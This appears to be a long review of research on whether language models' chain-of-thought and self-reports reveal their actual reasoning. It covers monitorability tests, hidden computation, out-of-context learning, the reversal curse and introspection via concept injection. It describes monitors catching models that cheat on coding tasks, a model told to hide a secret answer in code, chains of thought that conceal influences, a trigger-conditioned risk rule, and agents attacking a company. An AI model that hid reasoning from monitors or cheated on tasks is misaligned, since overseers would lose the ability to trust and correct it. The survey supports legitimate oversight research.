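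Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built tests of monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can infer facts about a model's behavior from what that model writes. Depending on the test, the monitor must determine whether a hint changed the model's answer, which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on both how often the monitor detects behavior that occurred and how often it correctly reports that none did. Monitors generally did better when the chains of thought were longer, and much better with the chains of thought than with the model's actions alone.

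OpenAI directly tested whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes mathematics problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Researchers asked it to solve one of them secretly during a programming task and hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier. Even so, the model seems unable to carry out long reasoning while writing only about something else.

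This reply supports the claim that some of the work has to appear in the text if a problem takes many consecutive steps. It doesn't show that the text is faithful in general, because the text can still omit why the model chose one approach over another, a choice that may have taken only a single forward pass.

### Monitorability in 2026

How much a chain of thought reveals therefore depends on how much a model can do without one, and that amount is growing. In a *Safety overview* (2026) published with Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It added that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. But Astra's chains of thought also revealed less in tests without that instruction.

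Most of this decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap between the models mostly closed, but it persisted in two sets of tests. In one set, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, yet the reasons in its chains of thought looked independent of that opinion. Astra cited the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, the reverse of the pattern in *Lie to Me*. So neither the chain of thought nor the final answer is consistently the better guide to what influenced a model.

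Astra can also shape its chain of thought on request. OpenAI gave models instructions to follow while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the researchers asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, though the text played no visible part in producing the answer.

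An informal test by Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, gives a better idea of how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. In the simplest version of one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions described Belgrade indirectly, as the furthest-downstream capital on a river, and then described the river indirectly as well. The models had to answer in one word, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens.

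| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and Subramani chose these questions from a set of 24 because they were instructive. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. The drop in the last row shows that there is still a limit to what Astra can work out silently, but it can answer some questions without writing out the steps that Sol would have needed to write.

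### Models that reason in activations

A change in architecture might explain part of this. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a word. If a block of b layers runs r times, the longest chain of unwritten steps grows from L to L + (r − 1) × b. Looping can cut the computing power needed for a given performance by 50% to 90%, according to studies that Kahn cites, so developers have a commercial reason to use it.

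Looping could particularly help with questions like the one about Belgrade. In an ordinary model, if the layers that store a fact come before the layer that determines the fact is needed, the model can't look it up until the next word. A loop sends the activations back through those layers for another lookup, and activations can carry far more information than a single written word. Subramani considers this a likely explanation for Astra's results, even though he understands the added depth to be modest.

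OpenAI disagrees. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The system card does not attribute any of the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought specifically to architectural changes. It reports that this control rose during reinforcement learning and was correlated with the ability to do more without written reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

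Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. With enough loops, a model could complete long calculations without writing anything down, so the argument that long reasoning must pass through words would no longer apply to it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that Pachocki co-signed a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Such monitoring remains useful for now. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought to piece together what had happened. If models stopped writing out their reasoning, investigators would have to rely instead on tools that read activations, such as the J-lens.

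### One answer and the knowledge behind it

Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would describe only how the model solved one problem, not where else it uses the same features. Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature that adds 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting the minute at which an observation ended, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it was predicting the year of publication. That year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

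If the model had written out its reasoning about the citation, the text might have included the volume number and the journal's age. There would have been no reason for it to include the fact that the model uses the same memorized entry for sums, observation times and citations, because that is not a step in dating the volume.

Chains of thought do include individual facts. To answer the question about Belgrade's airport in writing, a model would have to name the inventor. But such facts appear only when a problem calls for them, and general tendencies rarely appear. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested favored option (A) on question after question, and each explanation discussed only the question at hand. A person could have worked out the tendency by reading hundreds of these explanations alongside the answers, but the explanation of the model would then come from that person. To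 get it from the model, someone would have to ask for the general rule, and a rule the model learned from examples may not be stated in any text it was given.

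## Stating facts and rules that were learned only through training

Researchers can test whether a model can state such a rule by fine-tuning it on examples that follow the rule, without describing the rule, and then asking what the rule is. The examples are not in the prompt when the model answers, so a correct answer has to come from the weights. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. The models in the main experiments were not trained to report what they had learned, unlike models with introspection adapters or models trained to report how heavily they weigh each factor in a decision.

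### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five real cities codenames such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on about 5,000 statements per city, which gave its distance or compass direction from known cities but never its real name. One statement was that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance only narrows the location to a large circle, so identifying the city as Paris requires combining several statements. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just pick a close neighbor, and the researchers added noise to the distances to keep them from matching figures the model had memorized.

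When asked which city a codename stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use this knowledge to identify a food typical of the city's country, giving it a probability of 57% when the other options were foods from neighboring countries. They predicted distances from the coded city to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, but did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because their training never required them to write such short distances.

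A model might name Paris simply because it names Paris often, so Treutlein and colleagues usually compared each score with how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different codename. They also tested whether the model might be recalling training statements and working out the answer when asked. They put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, again allowing no written reasoning, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had drawn the conclusion during training. However, the researchers did not try to maximize the prompted model's performance, and GPT-4 did better with the statements in its prompt in preliminary tests.

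### Coins, functions and hidden variables

Four other tasks varied what the model had to infer.

| Task | Each training example | What the model had to state | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a biased coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but above chance |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a codename | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, weak when they combined multiplication and addition |
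| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the right value |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, but above chance |

The coin task shows that the models could combine evidence from many flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but the probabilities they gave to possible answers reflected it. Models trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin, and this difference was enough to match 22 of 24 models to the right coin.

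In the function task, the models could define even x + 883, which they are unlikely to have seen often before. The mixture task used functions just as simple, and the models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they were poor at saying which functions they had learned. Unlike the function task, the mixture task had no codename. A question about "City 50337" contains an expression that appeared in every training statement about that city, while a question about two unnamed functions contains no such expression.

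GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so the improvement was in stating or using what it had learned. Both models are now several generations old. The researchers chose their tasks to show that this ability exists, and they describe it as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

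### Where the words come from

The internal change that lets a model trained to predict distances say "Paris" may be small. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along one direction, so the adapter acted much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behavior in a particular way. Steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch worked at least as well as the adapters.

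Their hypothesis is that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about the city's country, food and name. Training on distances produces a vector that pushes the codename towards this representation, which links the codename to the rest of what the model has learned about Tokyo. If this is right, the model is connecting the codename to a concept it can already describe, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could describe a rule for which it has no concept.

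Some of the evidence fits this hypothesis less well. The vectors learned in training looked nothing like the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the codename. They also differed considerably between training runs. The effect also depended on which layers the adapter covered. When it covered all of them, the models could hardly answer any questions about the cities or functions, probably because they had fitted the training examples too closely.

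### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a model's own behavior. They fine-tuned models to always choose a gamble, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over a smaller but certain reward. Nothing in the training data labeled either option as risky, yet the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about themselves afterwards.

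Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used open models to repeat this experiment and two others from the original paper. In one, they trained a model to write code with security flaws. In the other, the model had to get a user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself. The questions about risk included a choice between "risk" and "safety" and a rating from 0 to 100. In another question, they told the model it had been fine-tuned on lotteries and asked in which direction.

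The models' replies matched their training in 100% of cases for gambling and 82–85% for insecure code. For the secret word, they matched in 56–72% of cases, depending on the word and the adapter's size. A very small adapter in a single layer did about as well as a large one across all layers, except in the word game, where it did somewhat worse.

These scores measure something easier than an unprompted explanation. A model that has to choose between "risk" and "safety" needs only a slight leaning towards one of them. The model can also tell from the question about lotteries that there is something to report and what it concerns. In one version of the word game, the model picked its word from a list of ten.

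A steering vector could also produce the right answer without the model examining its own behavior. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose safe options and used the logit lens to see which tokens its vector made more likely. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduction" in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". A constant push towards caution would make a model choose the safe option and say "safety" when asked what it prefers. The report would then be true and have the same cause as the behavior, unlike the account of carrying the one. But the same push might also lead the model to call other people cautious. Asking it about someone else, much as Blandfort and Pawar asked about AI agents in general, would help show whether it does.

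Bozoukov and colleagues found no shared mechanism behind models' reports on gambling and on code. The gambling and code vectors were nearly unrelated, and removing one from the other made almost no difference. When the gambling vectors were added to a model and it was asked about its code, it gave the insecure-code answer only about 20% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught each model one thing about itself rather than a general ability to describe what it has learned.

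### Memorized text that cannot answer a question

The models could describe themselves as "risk-seeking" even though that description never appeared in their training data. In other experiments, models could not state facts that their training text contained in full.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created six-sentence biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, giving details such as birth date, university and employer. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later gives her employer as Meta Platforms. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning ruled out the possibility that the models did not understand the questions.

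With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because these always came directly after the name. Larger models and more repetition did not help, even when a model saw each biography 1,350 times. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

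Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's activations to find where in a biography a given fact became available to it. When the model had been trained on a single version of each biography, a probe's accuracy at predicting Anya's employer started near 2%, about the level of chance, and stayed there until just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had learned something like "a person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, worked at Meta", so a question that contains only Anya's name doesn't give it enough to recall her employer. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions, the probe could predict the employer as soon as her name had appeared.

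Changing the order of the sentences helps because it makes the other facts unreliable cues. If the university sometimes comes before the employer and sometimes after it, only the name always comes first, so the model learns to predict the employer from the name. Five different orders of the same sentences raised accuracy to 70%, while five rewordings in a fixed order raised it to 41%.

The models also did better when questions about half the people were part of their original training instead of coming afterwards. They then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Training on varied biographies of some people improved the answers about people who had only one, too.

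The experiment used small models and artificial text. Real text about famous people comes in many wordings and orders, which would explain why large models easily answer questions about them. An obscure fact may appear in only one form, and a model could then hold it in its weights without being able to state it when asked. This would fit the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in frontier models.

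### Facts that work in one direction

Training a model on varied wordings of a fact does not help it state the fact in reverse if the two halves always come in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order, with the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

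After training on facts with the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences had put the name first, it never could, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named correctly, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

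A simple explanation is that training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the film's title more likely after her name. The model doesn't have to predict her name from the title, so training doesn't strengthen that link. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes part of the problem to the training objective. The curse applies to arbitrary pairings, such as a name and a film. In *Connecting the Dots*, however, models could work out a function's input from its output after seeing only the opposite order, probably because they already knew how to invert simple functions.

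One remedy is to train models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* and found that the models answered reversed questions far better. They argue that more ordinary data would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a collection the size of the internet.

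The reversal curse still held for standard training in 2026. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on some facts in one order and others in both orders. Its accuracy on reversed questions about the one-order facts stayed near 0%. They then trained the model to fill gaps by showing it each sentence with a part missing, followed by the complete sentence. This raised accuracy to 45% on facts about invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to zero if the gap never covered the name that the reversed question asked for.

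Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably learned a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than as one entry that they could read in either direction. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and a step between two unrelated facts. However, a linear test could have missed a more complicated link between a fact and its reverse.

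A model that reasons before answering can work around its inability to recall a fact in reverse. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list actors and recall each one's mother, which is the direction it knows. This works only if the model thinks of the right actor. The method may partly explain why reasoning recovered so many facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, where half the questions were reversed.

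### Recognizing an answer and producing it

Thinking of the right candidate can be the hardest part. The researchers behind *Inside-Out* measured this by asking how well a model can rank possible answers. Suppose a method S gives a score to each answer to a question q. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of pairs)

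The score can come from what the model expresses, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe on the model's activations. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average K than every expressed score.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The example has two correct and four wrong answers, so there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The probability of writing each answer ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, the "True" test in five, and the probe in all eight.

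Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best expressed score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%, so the models often failed because they had not proposed the right answer.

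One objection is that recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, since the candidate answer is itself a cue. The words "Volvo Buses" may trigger an association with the B58 that the question alone did not. This could explain why the "True" test did better than the probability of writing the answer, but not why the probe did better still, because the "True" test and the probe were both given the candidate. The probe might also add knowledge of its own, a risk the researchers reduced by using a simple linear probe and testing it on questions outside its training set. Their definition ignores related facts, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

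Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found signs of unexpressed answers without using a probe. When a model says that the capital of Washington state is Seattle, "Olympia" can still be among its most probable tokens. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of its five most probable tokens matched 57.9% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer.

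They also found that allowing a model to say "unsure" hid some correct answers. Blocking that reply raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on well-known subjects from 11.2% to 23.0%. But forcing a model to guess also produces wrong answers, so the higher accuracy does not show that the model could tell which guesses were right.

### Knowing that a problem has no solution

A model's answer can also contradict its internal judgment about a problem. When a mathematical problem lacks a necessary condition, language models often invent a solution instead of pointing out that none exists. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looked for the source of this error in the activations of seven models, using 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions that were unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory.

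For each model, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether a problem was actually solvable and another to predict whether the model's written reasoning treated it as solvable. They call what the first probe detects "knowledge" and what the second detects "verbalization". Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, so the directions overlapped but were clearly distinct.

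The verbalization direction accounted for most of the difference in activations between models that invented a solution to an unsolvable problem and models that declined. Hints in the prompt also mainly affected verbalization. When Gemma 4 31B was given a strong hint that a problem might be unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's verdict changed in 55% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's verdict changed in 8%. The hint seems to have changed what the model was about to say much more than its assessment of the problem. Pushing activations along the two probes' directions could also make models better at declining unsolvable problems.

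The word "knowledge" is too strong here. Xiros and colleagues trained that probe on the true status of each problem rather than the model's own judgment, and it may partly be detecting signs that someone had altered the text. Two probes trained to predict different things also usually point in somewhat different directions, so the stronger evidence is that hints moved one much more than the other. For Llama 3.1 8B with a milder hint, though, that difference was not statistically significant.

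### Questions that do not trigger the rule

Training links what a model writes to the text that came before it, so a question works best when it contains cues from that earlier text. Questions about facts usually do, because they name their subject, such as City 50337 in a question about that city, or Anya in a question about her employer.

The cue for a rule of behavior is the situation in which the model applies the rule, and a question about the rule may not recreate that situation. For example, a model that assumes doctors are male will apply this rule when it writes about a doctor. But if someone asks the model whether it has any biases, the prompt doesn't mention a doctor, and the model may instead draw on what people have written about bias in language models.

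Wang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, also taken from Betley and colleagues. They trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks if a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. The model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked whether the trigger existed, it answered less accurately than it had before the training. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on this task, so a model can sometimes report such a rule.

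Surprisingly, a constant steering vector was enough to teach the model this conditional behavior. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector makes the model attend to the trigger, and that the information it picks up there pushes it towards risk. Without the trigger, the model would not get this push. This would explain why a model that always gambles can call itself risk-seeking, since the push is present for every prompt, including questions about the model itself. In a model with a trigger, a question would produce the push only if it contained the trigger, which the person asking would have to know already.

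## Whether models can observe their own internal states

Introspection is the observation of one's own internal states, as when a person notices that they are worried or have been thinking about lunch. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to such states. If a language model lacks privileged access, its explanations of itself can contain only what an outsider with the same evidence could work out. A model can also report its traits correctly without introspection. For example, if a constant push towards caution makes a model both act cautiously and call itself cautious, its report is true even though it hasn't observed anything about itself.

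### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about how much a model must do to count as introspecting. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause it. They report that, after writing a sentence, a model correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A high temperature tends to produce stranger text.

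Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model could judge its sampling temperature correctly just by reading its own sentence. Their experiment, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarizes, supports the objection. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well, and neither did better than guessing. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require privileged self-access, meaning that a model's report must be more reliable than any report an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

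Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions instead:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This influence must stay inside the model and not pass through text the model has already written.
- The model must register the fact about itself before putting it into words.

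The last condition excludes a case in which researchers stimulate the neurons that make a model output "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then output "love" because the stimulation has made that the most probable next word, not because it has recognized anything about itself.

The report about temperature meets neither definition, but the two definitions can disagree. Suppose a model reads the question about the animal that spins webs and is asked what it is representing. If it answers "a spider" because it has detected that its representation of a spider is active, it meets Lindsey's conditions. It does not meet the requirement of Song, Lederman and colleagues, because anyone who read the question could give the same answer. A model that predicts its own answer by silently computing it may meet their requirement but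 not Lindsey's, since an outsider may be unable to match the prediction, yet the model need not have detected anything about itself. For someone who wants to learn from a model's explanations, the comparison with an outsider is probably the more useful test.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues made this comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to continue the text "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should reply "u". They asked about a property of the answer because a model could give the answer itself just by continuing the text. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

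Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guesses the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on sets of prompts not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To see whether the examples alone could explain such results, they also trained models on each other's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior made little difference after the first 10,000.

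They also changed a model's behavior to see whether its predictions about itself would change to match. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no new examples of self-prediction. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves within a single forward pass. If a model is asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, some layers would work out "Fuji" and later ones would pick out the "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since writing either text takes many forward passes. Self-prediction of this kind is also of limited use because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who wants to know how a model would respond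 can just run it.

Llama's advantage in predicting its own behavior disappeared for general tendencies, which would be more useful to know. When predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time.

### Judgments about grammar

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama poorly just because the two models differ in many ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) addressed this by including nearly identical models, such as two versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting weights.

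They tested grammar, where a model's knowledge is unusually easy to measure. Take the sentences "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model that has learned the rule should find the first one more probable. The researchers measured this direct preference as

direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English. They calculated its stated preference in the same way, from the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both sentence orders. If a model introspects, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

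Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such advantage across 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Models usually picked the right sentence, whether their preferences were stated or measured directly. But on sentence pairs where models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. It was also no higher within a model than between very similar models. They got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text, including nonsense texts with no right answer.

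The comparison with a near-twin is strict, because if two models know almost the same things, a report that comes from one model's knowledge will also fit the other. But then the correlation within each model should have been high, and it was not. The models seem to answer questions about grammar using something other than the knowledge they use to produce sentences. They show a gap between following a rule and being able to state it, even though the training text contains many explicit statements of grammar rules. The result might not hold for larger commercial models or for models trained to predict their own behavior, such as those of Binder and colleagues.

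### Injecting a concept

Self-prediction and grammar tests compare a model's statements with its outputs, so they do not show what was in its activations when it made a report. Lindsey dealt with this by putting something there. The method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the activation as the model is about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. The difference is a concept vector for bread.
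2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the vector to the activations in one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. If h is the original activation, v the vector and α the chosen strength, the new activation is h + αv.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
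5. Repeat the question without an injection to see how often the model raises a false alarm.

A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently and said it detected a thought before naming the injected concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and other models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never claimed to detect one.

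The order of detecting and naming matters because a model can discover an injection by reading its own output. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that the word was odd. Models tended to miss weak injections, while with strong ones the injected concept dominated the reply. Injecting "vegetables", for example, produced the statement that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

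The vectors did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias toward yes does not seem to explain its reports. To test whether the model claimed detections only as a way to talk about bread, Lindsey also invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. The replies also contained details that nobody could verify, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense". Lindsey treats only the detection and the concept's name as established, and acknowledges that the experiment does not directly show that the model registered a fact about itself.

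Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's earlier reply, where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. But when he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model described the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text. The second explanation was false, since Lindsey had inserted the word both times.

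### Detecting something without knowing what

Lindsey counted detecting and naming a thought as a single success. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, injecting each concept at various layers. The percentages below exclude garbled and irrelevant replies, and the ranges run from the worst layer to the best.

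| Model | Detected an injection | Named it correctly | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 21.3% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When they detected one, they often named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. A model with partial access to the injected concept would probably make related guesses, such as "river" for "ocean". Qwen may treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama does not, and the researchers cannot fully explain its guesses.

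Even the correct names may not come from introspection. An injected bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" about anything, so the model could detect that something is wrong and start to guess, and the vector could then push it towards the right word. Two results fit this account. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

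There is also some doubt about the detections, because at many layers the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. At the other layers, Qwen still said yes to some absurd questions. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something about themselves, but only at certain layers.

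### How a model comes to say yes

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, a set of features in late layers, called gates, promotes the answer "no". Other features, soon after the layer of the injection, respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different features in this earlier group. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

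The model learns this circuit after its initial training on text. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The researchers also tested another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at successive stages of training. It still could not tell the difference after fine-tuning on good replies, but it could after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. Its detection rate was then 9.8 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The subject of the pairs made little difference, but the effect vanished when the researchers shuffled which reply counted as better. So models acquire some ability to detect injections from training that has nothing to do with injections, though it is unclear why comparing replies has this effect.

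Training can also hide the ability. Developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this made models deny injections as well. When they removed the direction in activation space associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Using the logit lens, Lederman and Mahowald found further signs of suppression. When their models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection. This difference shrank in the late layers.

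### The skeptical case

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. They say a test must require privileged access, so that the model cannot succeed using only cues in the input. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than merely using them.

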